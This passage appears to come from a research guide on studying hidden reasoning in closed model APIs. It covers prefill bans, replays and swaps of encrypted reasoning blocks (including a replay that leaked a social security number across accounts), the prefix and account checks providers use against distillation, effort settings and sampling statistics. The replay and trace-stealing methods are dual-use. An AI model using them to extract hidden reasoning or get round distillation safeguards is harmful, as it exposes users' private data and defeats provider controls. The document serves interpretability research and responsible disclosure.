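Google has also stopped accepting prefilled answers on its newer models. The change began with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, both released on 21 July 2026, and Google says it applies to all future models. The API returns a 400 error if the last non-empty turn in a request belongs to the model, so adding a blank user message after the prefill should not get around the check. In Google's example of a request that now fails, the user asks for "Hello world" in Spanish and the caller starts Gemini's reply with "Translation:".

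The Interactions API has the same restriction and rejects a request whose last input is of type `model_output`, according to Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*. Google recommends system instructions or structured outputs to developers who used prefill to prevent introductions or force a format. Neither alternative makes Gemini continue from a sentence the researcher has written.

The ban still allows inserted function calls that are followed by the function's result, because the result is not a model turn. A request that ended with the inserted call would fail.

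Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview predates the ban. Google tells developers moving from it to Gemini 4 to remove prefilled model turns, which implies that the older model accepts them. Gemini 3.5 Flash also predates the ban, but since 8 October 2026 the Gemini API has sent requests for it to 3.6 Flash. Prefills that used to work with 3.5 Flash on that API should now fail, and any newer results from the API labelled 3.5 Flash come from 3.6 Flash. Google Cloud still lists 3.5 Flash as a separate model.

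Even where prefilling works, Gemini may do some hidden reasoning before it continues the text. Google warns that `minimal`, the lowest thinking level, does not guarantee that thinking is off. A researcher who prefills "The answer is (" therefore can't assume that Gemini chooses the next letter without further reasoning.

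## Reusing an unedited reasoning block in another conversation

A caller who can't edit an encrypted reasoning block may still be able to reuse it in the wrong conversation. Sending an intact block anywhere other than its original place is called a replay. In the earlier example of 17 tickets at 24 euros each, a caller could ask about 16 tickets but send back the block from the 17-ticket conversation. The block's tag would still be valid, so the server could catch the switch only by checking where the block came from.

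### Green's replay tests

In tests that Matthew Green ran in May 2026 and described in *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning*, Anthropic's and OpenAI's APIs rejected altered reasoning blocks but accepted intact ones later in the same session, in other sessions and from other accounts. OpenAI's API also accepted blocks from one model in requests to another, but this worked less reliably with Claude.

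A server that accepts a block has probably decrypted it, but the model may still not use the contents. Most of Green's replays had no visible effect. In the clearest exception, GPT-5.5 reasoned about a social security number in one session. Green replayed the block in a new session on another account, and the same number appeared in the output, although nothing else in that session contained it. He does not report how often this happened.

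Green also tried to get the model to reveal data that he had told it to think about but not show the user. It mostly withheld the data, even when he replayed the block in a new session. This may be because the reasoning in the block included the instruction not to show it.

Green inferred that each company probably uses a single global key for all the reasoning it sends to callers, because a block from another account would not decrypt if each account had its own key. A shared key matters most to customers who have arranged for the provider not to keep their data, because it protects everyone's reasoning. He also warned developers of chat applications to stop users from inserting reasoning blocks into the conversation data.

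Green reported the results to OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce them, and he sent his scripts too late to change that. Anthropic saw no security implications in replays but said it might add a warning to its developer documentation. Green still recommended that both companies prevent replays across sessions and accounts.

### Earlier rejections by OpenAI

Green's result for OpenAI conflicts with a report from three months earlier. In *Incident Report*, Kankute, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) describe a failure in LiteLLM, their software for spreading requests across several deployments of a model. When a follow-up request went to a deployment belonging to a different organisation, OpenAI's API returned the error "Encrypted content organization_id did not match the target organization." A user in the forum thread *Codex App* got the same error after switching from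 a ChatGPT login to an API key.

Green may have used two accounts in the same organisation, or OpenAI may have applied the check only to some requests or changed it between February and May. He does not say which organisations his accounts belonged to. OpenAI failed to reproduce his result, which is weak evidence that the check was active when it tried.

The error does not rule out a global key. Kankute and colleagues write that OpenAI encrypts each item with the organisation's own key, but one would then expect a general decryption failure. This message shows that the server could identify which organisation the block came from. A reply in *Codex App* makes a similar point and suggests a common outer layer of encryption. The server may have decrypted the block with a shared key and then compared the organisation IDs, or it may have found the ID outside the encrypted text.

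Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) later showed that replays were a wider problem. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, they found that blocks were widely interchangeable among the models of each of the three providers, and they used this to recover hidden reasoning.

### Swapping whole traces between questions

If an API accepts reasoning blocks from other conversations, a researcher can swap one reasoning trace for another without being able to read either. In the ticket example, the researcher runs both conversations up to the exchange-rate lookup, swaps their reasoning blocks, supplies the rate of 1.10 and lets the model finish.

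| Question in the conversation | Source of the reasoning block | Answer if the model follows the question | Answer if it follows the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 tickets | 17 tickets | $448.80 | $448.80 |
| 17 tickets | 16 tickets | $448.80 | $422.40 |
| 16 tickets | 16 tickets | $422.40 | $422.40 |
| 16 tickets | 17 tickets | $422.40 | $448.80 |

Suppose the model answers the 16-ticket question with $448.80, the swapped block's value, in 30 of 100 runs with that block and in none of 100 runs with the question's own block. The swap then changed the answer to $448.80 in about 30% of runs, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. This is causal evidence, because the researcher changed only the block.

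The visible parts of the two conversations must not reveal the answer. Here both contain the same tool call, a request for the euro-to-dollar rate. If the model had instead sent "408 euros" to a currency converter, it could have taken the figure from that call without needing the reasoning.

The length of the new reasoning is a second measure. In another experiment, Green showed that this length can reveal what a model is doing out of sight. He gave a model a secret byte and asked for a long calculation if a particular bit was 1 and a short one if it was 0. Over 80 trials, both the amount of reasoning and the response time helped to distinguish the two cases. In a swap test, a model that discards the foreign block and starts again should write more new reasoning than one that only converts 408 euros. But the extra length could also come from reasoning about the mismatch, so length alone would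 not show which of these happened.

Both traces come from the same model, so they are likely to be more alike in style than traces from two different models. The swap still has several limits:

- **Unknown content.** The researcher has at most a summary of each trace. The answer in the original conversation suggests what the trace concluded, but not which steps it contained.
- **No edits.** The researcher can't change 408 to 398 and leave the rest alone. The 17-ticket trace probably also restates the question, so an answer of $448.80 may mean that the model took the number of tickets from the trace, not that it relied on the arithmetic.
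- **Uncertain delivery.** The API may accept a request but remove the block before the model sees it, so the researcher has to confirm that the block got through.

Green tested whether replays worked but did not measure how a swapped trace affects answers. Anthropic and OpenAI have since blocked such swaps on their newest models.

### Anthropic's prefix check

On 31 August 2026, Anthropic began to enforce a check on what comes before each thinking block. It works as follows:

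1. When Claude writes a thinking block, the API ties it to the system prompt, the tool descriptions and all the earlier messages.
2. The caller sends the block back in a later request.
3. The API compares everything before the block with what was there when Claude wrote it.
4. If they match, the block stays in Claude's input.
5. If they differ, the API either rejects the request or drops the block, depending on a setting in the request.

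The `prefix_mismatch_behavior` setting determines how the API handles a mismatched thinking block. By default, it is set to `error`, and the API returns a 400 error. With `drop_block`, according to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, the API removes the mismatched block and every thinking block after it. Claude then answers without that reasoning. The response lists the removed blocks in `input_transformations`, with the reason `prefix_binding_mismatch`. To use the setting, the caller must send a beta header, an extra line in the request that turns on a feature still in testing.

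The 17-ticket block would fail this check in the 16-ticket conversation because the user's message is different. With `drop_block`, an answer of $422.40 would be as uninformative as it is on GPT-6.2.

Callers can add messages to the end, change the effort level or output limit, and remove old thinking blocks, starting with the oldest, without affecting the check. The API compares linked image files rather than the links, so a new link to the same file passes. The block should also pass in an exact copy of its own conversation up to that point, which lets a researcher sample new continuations but not swap traces between questions.

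Anthropic says the error message usually ends with a sentence identifying what changed, such as the tools list or a particular message. The token-counting endpoint runs the same check, so researchers can test a history without generating a response from Claude.

### Models and accounts covered

Whether the API enforces the check depends on the model and on when the caller's account was created. For some models, the API also runs a separate account check and accepts a reasoning block only from the account that produced it or a linked account.

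| Models | Enforces the prefix check by default for | Has the account check |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | All accounts | Yes |
| Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | Accounts created on or after 31 August 2026 | Yes |
| Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 | Accounts created on or after 31 August 2026 | No |
| Opus 5, Sonnet 5, Fable 5 and earlier models | None | No |

Anthropic's guides contradict each other about Mythos 5.1. The migration guide says the model does not run the prefix check, but the guide to preserved thinking (Anthropic's name for these rules) lists it among the models the rules cover.

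On Fable 5.1 and the three 5.5 models, the API merely records mismatches for older accounts. Two researchers could run the same code on Opus 5.5 and get different results if one opened an account in July and the other in October. Setting `prefix_mismatch_behavior` in every request avoids this by turning the check on for any account. To find out whether an account is covered by default, a researcher can send an edited history without the beta header. A 400 error that mentions the header means the account is covered.

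Anthropic introduced the check to counter distillation, which it says often relies on altered conversations and thousands of fake accounts. A model trained on Claude's reasoning can gain some of Claude's abilities without its safeguards against misuse, such as for cyberattacks or weapons. Anthropic applied the check to new accounts first because it saw the most distillation-related abuse there.

A researcher who replays many reasoning blocks in altered conversations may look much like someone distilling the model. Anthropic also uses classifiers to detect distillation, and these could flag large swap experiments even on older models without the prefix check. Asking Anthropic first would be sensible.

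The account check also helps protect privacy. A developer who publishes a transcript can't see the contents of its encrypted blocks, which may include personal information. The check helps stop someone else from using Claude to extract that information. It also makes it harder for banned distillers to continue old transcripts from a new account.

If a block comes from an unlinked account, the API drops it without an error. According to Anthropic, "account" means the whole organisation on the Claude API and the AWS account on Amazon Bedrock. Organisations with the same parent organisation on Anthropic's platform are linked automatically. Two universities that share transcripts would usually not be linked, so neither could replay blocks the other had collected from Fable 5.2.

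On several recent models, including Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, the API can also omit a reasoning block that came from another account if that account is no longer in good standing.

### Which Claude models read each other's blocks

Anthropic also limits which models can use a block. In general, newer models can read the reasoning of older ones, but not the other way round:

| Model | Blocks it can read |
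|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Haiku 4.5 and earlier Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models | Those of any model in this group |
| Opus 5 | Its own and those of Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Haiku 4.5 and earlier Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | All those that Opus 5 can read, plus each other's and Mythos Preview's |
| Fable 5.1 | Its own and those of Mythos 5.1, Fable 5, Mythos 5, Opus 5 and earlier models |

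A newer model cannot always read an older model's reasoning blocks. Opus 5.5 came out three weeks after Fable 5.1 but cannot read its blocks. When a model can't read a block, the API leaves it out of that request without returning an error or charging for it. If the caller switches back to the original model and has kept the block in the history, that model can read it again.

These rules allow a version of the handover experiment by von Recum and colleagues, in which one model finished another's reasoning. A researcher could begin a conversation with Opus 5 and continue it with Fable 5.1, since changing the model does not count as editing the history. Comparing this with a conversation that Fable 5.1 handles alone would show whether Opus 5's part makes a difference. To separate the effect of the hidden reasoning from that of the visible replies, the researcher would also need a version with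 Opus 5's thinking blocks removed.

Researchers cannot run the reverse test, in which Opus 5 continues from Fable 5.1's reasoning, because the API would drop the blocks. They can compare both directions with Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, which can read each other's reasoning blocks. In every case, they can switch models only where a response ended, whereas von Recum and colleagues could switch at a chosen point inside the reasoning trace.

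### Costs for ordinary software

Many applications edit a conversation's history for reasons that have nothing to do with distillation. The prefix check affects several common practices:

- **Temporary reminders.** A program may add a note after a tool's output and delete it in the next request. The deletion then invalidates any thinking that came after the note.
- **Changing instructions.** If the system prompt contains today's date, it changes overnight, and all the thinking in the conversation fails the check. Adding or removing a tool in the tools list has the same effect.
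- **Shortened histories.** A program may summarise old messages but keep the latest ones word for word, with their thinking blocks. Those blocks now follow a summary instead of the original messages, so they fail. Sending only the summary and a new user message works, because no old thinking remains.

Anthropic offers alternatives that leave the earlier text unchanged. A program can append a system message with the new date to the conversation, or have Anthropic's server shorten the history. A reminder can also expire after one turn, so that it stays in the transcript but Claude no longer sees it.

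Developers can choose `drop_block` to keep an old program running, but Claude may then repeat work it has already done. Dropping blocks once, for example when shortening a history, has little effect. A program that edits the history in every request loses both the reasoning and the discount for text the server has recently processed each time, so its costs can rise considerably.

The check makes it harder to delete private information. If a user pastes a password into a conversation, Claude may have repeated it in its hidden reasoning. Anthropic therefore tells developers to remove the password and every thinking block after the point where the password first appears. The conversation can then continue without that reasoning.

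Enforcement can also vary by provider when requests go through an intermediary. OpenRouter sends requests for Fable 5.1 to several providers, only some of which returned the error when OpenRouter wrote its guide. It passes the error on to the caller and drops blocks only if the caller asks it to. Researchers who use OpenRouter should record which provider handled each request.

### Changes at OpenAI and Google

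OpenAI now has similar rules. An older version of its guide, OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, recommended GPT-5.5 for most work and did not mention any removal of reasoning because of a changed model, organisation or history. It did tell callers to leave everything between the last user message and a tool's output untouched. In the current version, OpenAI describes the removal of reasoning items as one of its safeguards against distillation. Three changes other than an edited history can trigger it:

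- **Model.** The API removes the reasoning when the caller switches to another model family or to a less capable model in the same family. Compatible reasoning survives a move to a more capable model in that family.
- **Organisation.** The API removes reasoning that came from another organisation, or from a different workspace under a different user.
- **End user.** Applications can label each of their users with a `safety_identifier`. From GPT-6.2 on, the label must be the same in both requests or missing from both.

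In February, a block from another organisation caused an error, but under the current rules the request continues without the block. OpenAI's history check is also more lenient than Anthropic's, because it allows whole items to be deleted.

The guide lists no history check for models before GPT-6.2, so a ticket swap within one organisation may still work on GPT-6.1 Sol. A researcher would need to confirm this with a few test requests, because OpenAI may have safeguards that the guide does not describe.

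Much less is known about Google. Its guides to thought signatures set out where each signature must go, but do not mention a check that ties it to a conversation, an account or a model. The only sign of a change comes from Panfilov and colleagues, who told the affected providers about their findings before publication. They report that by August 2026, mitigations had stopped their main results, including those for Gemini, from being reproducible. They do not explain what Google changed. It may have restricted replays, or it may have made Gemini less likely to reveal its reasoning, in which case an ordinary trace swap could still work.

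## Cutting reasoning short, switching it off and sampling it again

API users who cannot write into a model's hidden reasoning can still limit its length, ask for less of it, sometimes switch it off, and send the same request many times. Repeating requests is a coarse form of the resampling that researchers do on open models. Length limits and effort levels do not show what the model would answer from part of a reasoning trace, as truncating that trace would.

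### Token limits

The caller can cap the length of a response with `max_tokens` on Claude or `max_output_tokens` on GPT and Gemini. The cap covers the reasoning and the visible answer together. If a researcher sets it to 30 to cut short the reasoning about 17 × 24, the server stops the model at the 30th token, mid-reasoning, and the response contains no answer. In early answering on an open model, the researcher would then close the trace and make the model answer.

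OpenAI warns that such a response can be empty and suggests reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first. In the forum thread *Responses API* (2026), a developer tested this on GPT-5.2-Codex with a question about a security flaw and a limit of 400 tokens. Of the five responses at each effort level, none were blank at low, two were blank at medium and all five were blank at high. The blank responses contained only reasoning items. Yao left GPT-5.5 out of his comparison partly because it often used its whole token allowance on reasoning.

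Developers can't simply send the unfinished reasoning back and ask for an answer, because the rule that a Claude message cannot end with a thinking block applies even if a user message follows it. The sample code in Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* continues a cut-off response by copying its visible text into a new assistant message and adding "Please continue from where you left off" as a user message. If Claude was still thinking when it stopped, there is no visible text to copy, so Claude starts again from the question.

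A researcher could try adding a few words after the thinking block, so that the message no longer ends with it. This would work only if the cut-off block had a valid signature, which Anthropic does not promise. Claude might also think again before answering. Closing the connection early does not help, because Claude and Gemini send the signature only at the end of a block.

On GPT models, returning a reasoning item without the output that followed it can cause the pairing error described earlier. OpenAI does not say whether a model can use the unfinished reasoning from a stored response.

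### Budgets and effort levels

The thinking budget on older Claude models is a target of at least 1,024 tokens, and Claude may stop well short of it. Claude models from 4.7 onwards reject budgets and take an effort level instead. OpenAI also uses effort levels. Google's equivalent is `thinking_level`. *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025) describes it as a control on the maximum depth of thinking.

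According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, the company writes both the budget and the effort level into the prompt. Both are therefore in Claude's context before it starts reasoning, so changing either one can change the trace from the start.

Suppose that at high effort a model multiplies 17 by 20, multiplies 17 by 4, adds the results and checks the total. At low effort it takes a shortcut. The figures here are invented:

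| Condition | Reasoning available when the model answers | Correct answers in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| High effort, full trace | All four steps | 99 |
| High effort, trace cut after the first step | "17 × 20 is 340" | 60 |
| Low effort | "17 × 25 is 425, and 425 − 17 is 408" | 97 |

Cutting the trace lowers the success rate by 39 percentage points, so the later steps of that trace mattered. Lowering the effort reduces the rate by only two points, because the model uses a shorter method. A researcher who treated low effort as truncation would wrongly conclude that the later steps hardly mattered.

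The effort setting can also change more than the reasoning. Anthropic says it controls how much work Claude puts into the whole response, so a difference between two effort levels may come partly from a longer visible answer or more tool calls.

### Models that can run without reasoning

The newest and most capable models mostly do not have an off switch:

| | Reasoning can be switched off | Lowest setting removes only some of it | No off setting |
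|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5 to 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and 5; Opus 5 and Haiku 5.5 at high effort or below | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5, all Fable and Mythos models |
| GPT | GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6; GPT-6 Sol and Luna; GPT-6.1 Terra | | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol |
| Gemini | 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Flash-Lite, for existing users | 3 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.6 Flash | 3.1 Pro, 3.8 Flash, 4 Argon |

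Sonnet 5.5 accepts the `between_tools` setting, which stops it from thinking before it responds but keeps its progress updates between tool calls. Without tools, it returns only text. The three Gemini models in the middle column accept the `minimal` level, which *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) treats as very light reasoning on Gemini 3 Flash.

A model whose reasoning can't be switched off may still skip it on some requests. Claude decides whether to reason on each request, at every effort level. For GPT-5.6, the effort level is only an upper limit, and the model may use no reasoning tokens on an easy prompt, according to the UK AI Security Institute's guide to Inspect, its software for evaluating models. In a comparison of answers with and without reasoning, the "with reasoning" group may therefore include answers the model gave without reasoning.

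The "without reasoning" half can also go wrong, because the model may still reason. If a researcher asks Inspect for no reasoning on Opus 5.5 or a Fable model, Inspect leaves out the thinking setting and the model reasons as usual. Inspect's guide also says that selecting "none" disables thinking on Gemini Flash models, but Google's *Gemini thinking* doesn't list that level. In a forum thread titled *Gpt-5.4 ignores reasoning_effort="none" when max_completion_tokens is used*, a developer reports 100 reasoning tokens with the token limit set and zero without it.

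All three providers report how many tokens each response used for reasoning, so researchers can check every run. The count doesn't include reasoning in the visible answer. Google Cloud warns that Gemini 2.5 Flash may still write reasoning-style text when its thinking budget is set to zero. Anthropic says that when thinking is off on Opus 5, telling the model in the system prompt not to think makes it more likely to leak internal tags.

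Asking for a direct answer does not reliably switch reasoning off either. *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (2026) tested six models through their APIs on questions about where objects are in an image. Even when the prompt asked for an answer without visible working, the models used hidden reasoning on 51.7% to 100% of questions, depending on the model and question set. That prompt therefore can't serve as a no-reasoning baseline for a prompt that asks for step-by-step working.

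The researchers then used the lowest setting that each API accepted. On one question set, GPT-6 Astra reasoned in only 0.3% of calls, although it has no setting that turns reasoning off. For Claude Opus 5.5, the share fell from 77.6% to 22.8%. Dropping the calls in which Claude still reasoned would not leave a fair sample, because Claude tends to reason on the questions it finds harder.

### What a comparison with reasoning off shows

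*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), a study of cognitive biases, compared GPT-5.1 with its thinking on and off, which held the weights constant. DeepSeek-R1 kept reasoning even with a thinking budget of zero, so the study compared it with a sibling model, DeepSeek-V3. Differences in training could explain part of that result.

If accuracy on a task falls when reasoning is off, reasoning helps the model with that task, but the comparison does not show which part of the reasoning helped. The model may have needed one particular calculation, or several steps that only work together.

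If accuracy stays the same when reasoning is switched off, the model can get the answer without the reasoning, but it may still use the reasoning when it is on. For example, a model might answer 17 × 24 correctly in 99 of 100 runs with reasoning and 98 of 100 without, yet still take its answer from the written total when it reasons. In that case, changing 68 (17 × 4) to 58 in an open model's reasoning might change the answer from 408 to 398.

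*PointerBench* (2026) tests whether models can find small targets on a computer screen. It includes a comparison of reasoning settings on the same 1,500 examples:

| Model | Off | Low | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51.6% | 70.8% | 72.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.7% | 66.9% | 72.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Not available | 81.8% | 83.2% |

Most of Luna's gain came from turning reasoning on, and raising it from low to medium added little. Sonnet did slightly worse with reasoning set to low than with it off. Fable 5 cannot run without reasoning, so its small gain from low to medium doesn't show how much it depends on reasoning.

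Sonnet's loss of 1.8 points is a net figure. It got 49 examples right only with reasoning off and 22 only at low effort, so the result changed on 71 examples. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since a model can answer the same question differently under the same setting.

### Drawing responses again

Researchers can send any question many times and count the answers. Each run produces new hidden reasoning, so the counts estimate how often the model gives each answer across all the traces it might write. According to the GPT-5.4 thread, OpenAI's Responses API cannot return several samples from one request, so 100 samples take 100 requests.

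Researchers can also hold part of the reasoning fixed. In the example of 17 tickets at 24 euros each, the model reasons and then asks for the exchange rate. The researcher saves that response, adds the rate of 1.10 and sends the same request 100 times. Every run continues from the same hidden reasoning, so the spread of answers shows how much that reasoning left undecided.

Continuing several saved responses can help show whether an error happened before or after the tool call. Suppose the researcher collects 20 different first responses, continues each five times, and gets 10 wrong answers out of 100. The mistake probably happened before the tool call if all ten come from two of the saved responses, and more likely afterwards if they come from ten different ones. This is like the sentence resampling of Bogdan and colleagues, but it branches at only one point, the end of the encrypted reasoning.

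A task with more tool calls has more branching points. After a tool result, Claude often answers without further thinking, so the answer comes from the reasoning it has already done. This resembles early answering, except that the model determines when it happens, and it probably happens more often when little work remains.

Researchers can't cut Claude's reasoning short by switching thinking off between a tool call and its result, because the API then also removes the earlier thinking from that turn, which is the reasoning they wanted to test. On models that allow it, they can switch thinking off once the turn is over. Anthropic's guide does not say whether Claude still receives the old reasoning then, so they would need to check by comparing input token counts with and without the old thinking blocks.

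### Temperature and answer probabilities

A model picks each token at random, weighted by probability. The temperature setting makes these probabilities more even or more lopsided, and at zero the model nearly always picks the most likely token. The `top_p` and `top_k` settings exclude unlikely tokens. Researchers often lower the temperature to make runs more repeatable, or raise it to see rarer outcomes.

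The newest closed models mostly don't allow this:

- Claude Opus 4.7 and later, Sonnet 5 and later, Haiku 5.5 and all Fable and Mythos models reject any value other than the default. From API version 2026-10-21, Anthropic rejects requests that include any of these settings, on every model.
- GPT-5.5 and later models reject temperature and `top_p` while reasoning is on. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reject them.
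- Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite accept the settings but ignore them, according to a post on Vincent Schmalbach's website. EvoLink, an API reseller, quotes Google as saying that future generations will return an error.

On those two Gemini models, runs set to temperatures of 0 and 1 use the same sampling, so a researcher who finds no difference between them could wrongly conclude that the model is very consistent.

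Lanham and colleagues read the probability of each answer letter directly. OpenAI's `logprobs` option can return token probabilities, but it has the same restrictions as temperature, so researchers can use it on GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Sol only with reasoning off. With reasoning on, they have to sample repeatedly to estimate how often the model gives each answer.

### How precise 100 samples are

If the model gives a particular answer in a share p of n independent runs, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 80 correct answers out of 100, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far in each direction, from roughly 72% to 88%.

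The difference between two success rates is less certain than either rate alone. If the model is right in 80 of 100 runs with reasoning and 70 of 100 without, the standard error of the 10-point gap is √(0.8 × 0.2/100 + 0.7 × 0.3/100), or about 6 points. The 95% interval is about −2 to 22 points, which includes zero. With 400 runs per condition and the same rates, it would be about 4 to 16.

This approximation is unreliable for rare behaviour. If an answer never appears in 100 runs, the formula gives a standard error of zero, but the true rate could still be around 3%. At that rate, the answer would not appear in any of 100 runs about 5% of the time.

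The runs also have to be independent samples of whatever the researcher wants to measure. A hundred continuations of one saved response show how often the model gives a particular answer after that piece of reasoning. To estimate how often the model gives that answer overall, the researcher needs many different first responses, even if the total number of requests stays the same.

Testing both conditions on the same questions can make a comparison much more precise. In *PointerBench*, treating Sonnet's two runs as separate samples of 1,500 questions would give the 1.8-point difference a standard error of about 1.7 points, too large to rule out chance. Matching the runs question by question leaves only the 71 questions whose results changed and reduces the standard error to about 0.6 points. The paired test gives a p-value of 0.002, so Sonnet's lower score is unlikely to be due to chance.

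## Putting editable reasoning in the prompt, the answer or a tool call

Repeated sampling and effort settings leave the wording of the reasoning to the model. To test a particular step in a closed model, researchers have put readable reasoning in places where the API accepts the caller's text. There are four such places, shown here with the false step from the 17 × 24 example:

| Substitute | How "17 × 4 is 58" reaches the model | How the model continues |
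|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The user's message contains the edited working and asks the model to carry on from it | It starts a new response |
| Visible answer | The model works in plain text with reasoning off, and the caller prefills an edited version | It continues the same text |
| Tool call | The model writes its working into a tool's text field, and the caller edits the field | It continues the same turn after the tool's result |
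| Edited history | An earlier, finished reply contains the false step | It starts a new response to a new user message |

A model that starts a new response can redo the sum from the question.

### Reasoning in the prompt

In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) used both the real edit and this substitute, though on different models. They studied vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and wrote a short false opening to the reasoning for each question. If a picture shows a lamp above a table, for example, the opening consists of a restatement of the question and the claim that the lamp is not above the table.

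With five open models of 7 billion parameters, the researchers placed the opening directly in the reasoning and let the model continue. They could not do this with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they put the opening in the prompt and insisted that the model start from it.

The open models' accuracy fell substantially. In two of them, the average probability of the correct answer letter dropped close to zero. Adding "But I think" after the false opening restored much of that probability. A correct opening raised accuracy, while a neutral sentence before the question ("This is an image.") hardly changed it, so the effect came mostly from what the added text said. Many correct answers followed reasoning that pointed to a different answer, which resembles the silent bypass that Jia and Mu describe.

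The closed models lost less accuracy, and Gemini 3.1 Pro held up best, though Zhao and colleagues chart the accuracies without listing the values. They also found that the closed models' answers agreed with their written reasoning more often. However, the prompt told the models to write this reasoning between tags in the visible answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro cannot run without hidden reasoning, so it may have reached an answer before writing any of the visible reasoning. The accuracies also exclude refusals and empty responses, which could make the closed models look more robust than they are.

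In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues put misleading text in both places on the same open models. The task was to draw a box around an object described in words. The researchers added a sentence that pointed to the wrong side of the picture, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reasoning. The table shows how much the overlap with the correct box shrank, relative to the model's normal result:

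| Model | Sentence in the user's message | Sentence in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceR | 39% | 80% |
| VLAA-Thinker | 6% | 22% |
| Vision-R1 | 13% | 11% |
| Video-R1 | 52% | 19% |

The wording differed slightly between the two positions, so position may not explain the whole difference. Still, a researcher who could write only in the user's message would have greatly underestimated the effect of a real edit on SpaceR and VLAA-Thinker, and overestimated it on Video-R1.

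*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) applies the same substitute to mathematics. The researchers gave o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet a first reasoning step in the prompt and told them to treat it as their own. They then compared accuracy and response length with and without that step.

Such an instruction may not control the hidden trace. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) tested whether open reasoning models would begin their thinking with the sentence "I am a large language model" when told to. Almost all of them failed. Zhao and colleagues report that their closed models reliably started from the supplied line, but the researchers could see only the visible text.

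Models can nevertheless make good use of reasoning in the prompt. In *Capable yet Parsimonious*, Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026) turned off several models' own reasoning and gave them another model's working on competition mathematics problems, without its final answer. When the working came from GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 4.8, every recipient was nearly as accurate as the model that wrote it. GPT-6 Astra's working was terser, and weaker recipients benefited less from it. Some gave a wrong answer even when the working stated the right one.

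Putting editable reasoning in the prompt, the answer or a tool call shows whether supplied reasoning can help or mislead a model, but not whether the model depends on its own trace in the same way.

### Reasoning in the visible answer

On a model that accepts prefill, such as Claude Opus 4.5, a researcher can turn reasoning off and run the 68-to-58 test described earlier on the visible working.

Wang and colleagues used a version of this to study tampering. They wrote reasoning for the option a model normally rejects and broke it off mid-sentence. For closed models, they turned off the model's own reasoning and placed the written reasoning in the visible answer, after a tag that opens a thinking section. In one example, they gave Opus 4.5 an argument for blockbuster games, but it still chose indie games, its usual preference.

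Opus 4.5 moved away from the supplied position in 48.6% of cases. When asked afterwards, it said the supplied text was its own in about half of these. Wang and colleagues warn that text inside thinking tags in a visible answer is not equivalent to hidden reasoning.

Turning reasoning off can change how a model handles errors. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) inserted mistakes into models' own output and counted how often they still reached the right answer. The open model Qwen3-32B did so 4.5% of the time with thinking off and 89.4% with thinking on. For Qwen3-14B, the figures were 11.7% and 84.3%. Each model had the same weights in both modes. A test on visible working with reasoning off could therefore greatly overstate how likely a model is to follow a false step when it reasons normally.

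Newer Claude models reject prefill, so this test does not work on them. If their reasoning also cannot be turned off, the visible working may be a tidy account of a conclusion the model already reached in its hidden trace.

Asking a model to show its working can also trigger the `reasoning_extraction` refusals described earlier. Anthropic says this might happen on Opus 5 and 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, and Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. The refusal category appears in the response's `stop_details` field.

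Zhao and colleagues asked for an "internal monologue", and *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* asked for the full thinking process. Either wording might trigger a refusal on current Claude models, though asking for the steps of a sum is more ordinary than asking for hidden thoughts. Researchers should record the refusal category and report refusals separately, because leaving them out could bias the sample. Sonnet 5 and Haiku 5.5 are better candidates for this kind of test because they are not on Anthropic's list and can run with thinking off.

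### Reasoning in a tool call

A caller can also define a tool that does no calculation but has a text field where the model writes its working. The caller can read and edit this input. If the model writes "17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68", the caller can change 68 to 58 before sending the call back with a neutral result. The model then finishes its answer within the same turn.

This test makes sense only if the model can do real work in the field. Luo and colleagues measured accuracy on 80 competition mathematics problems with reasoning off, with normal hidden reasoning, and with reasoning in a tool call:

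| Model | Reasoning off | Hidden reasoning | Reasoning in a tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.5% | 86.3% | 85.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.5% | 77.5% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25.0% | 97.5% | 91.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not available | 97.5% | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (open) | 30.5% | 70.0% | 73.3% |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 21.4% | 89.9% | 84.3% |

Astra's last figure is harder to interpret, because its hidden reasoning cannot be turned off and it used a low level of it alongside the tool. On 100 programming problems, all four closed models with the tool came within three percentage points of their accuracy with hidden reasoning. Reasoning helped less on 100 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects. Opus 4.8, for example, scored 24% with reasoning off, 27% with the tool and 33% with hidden reasoning.

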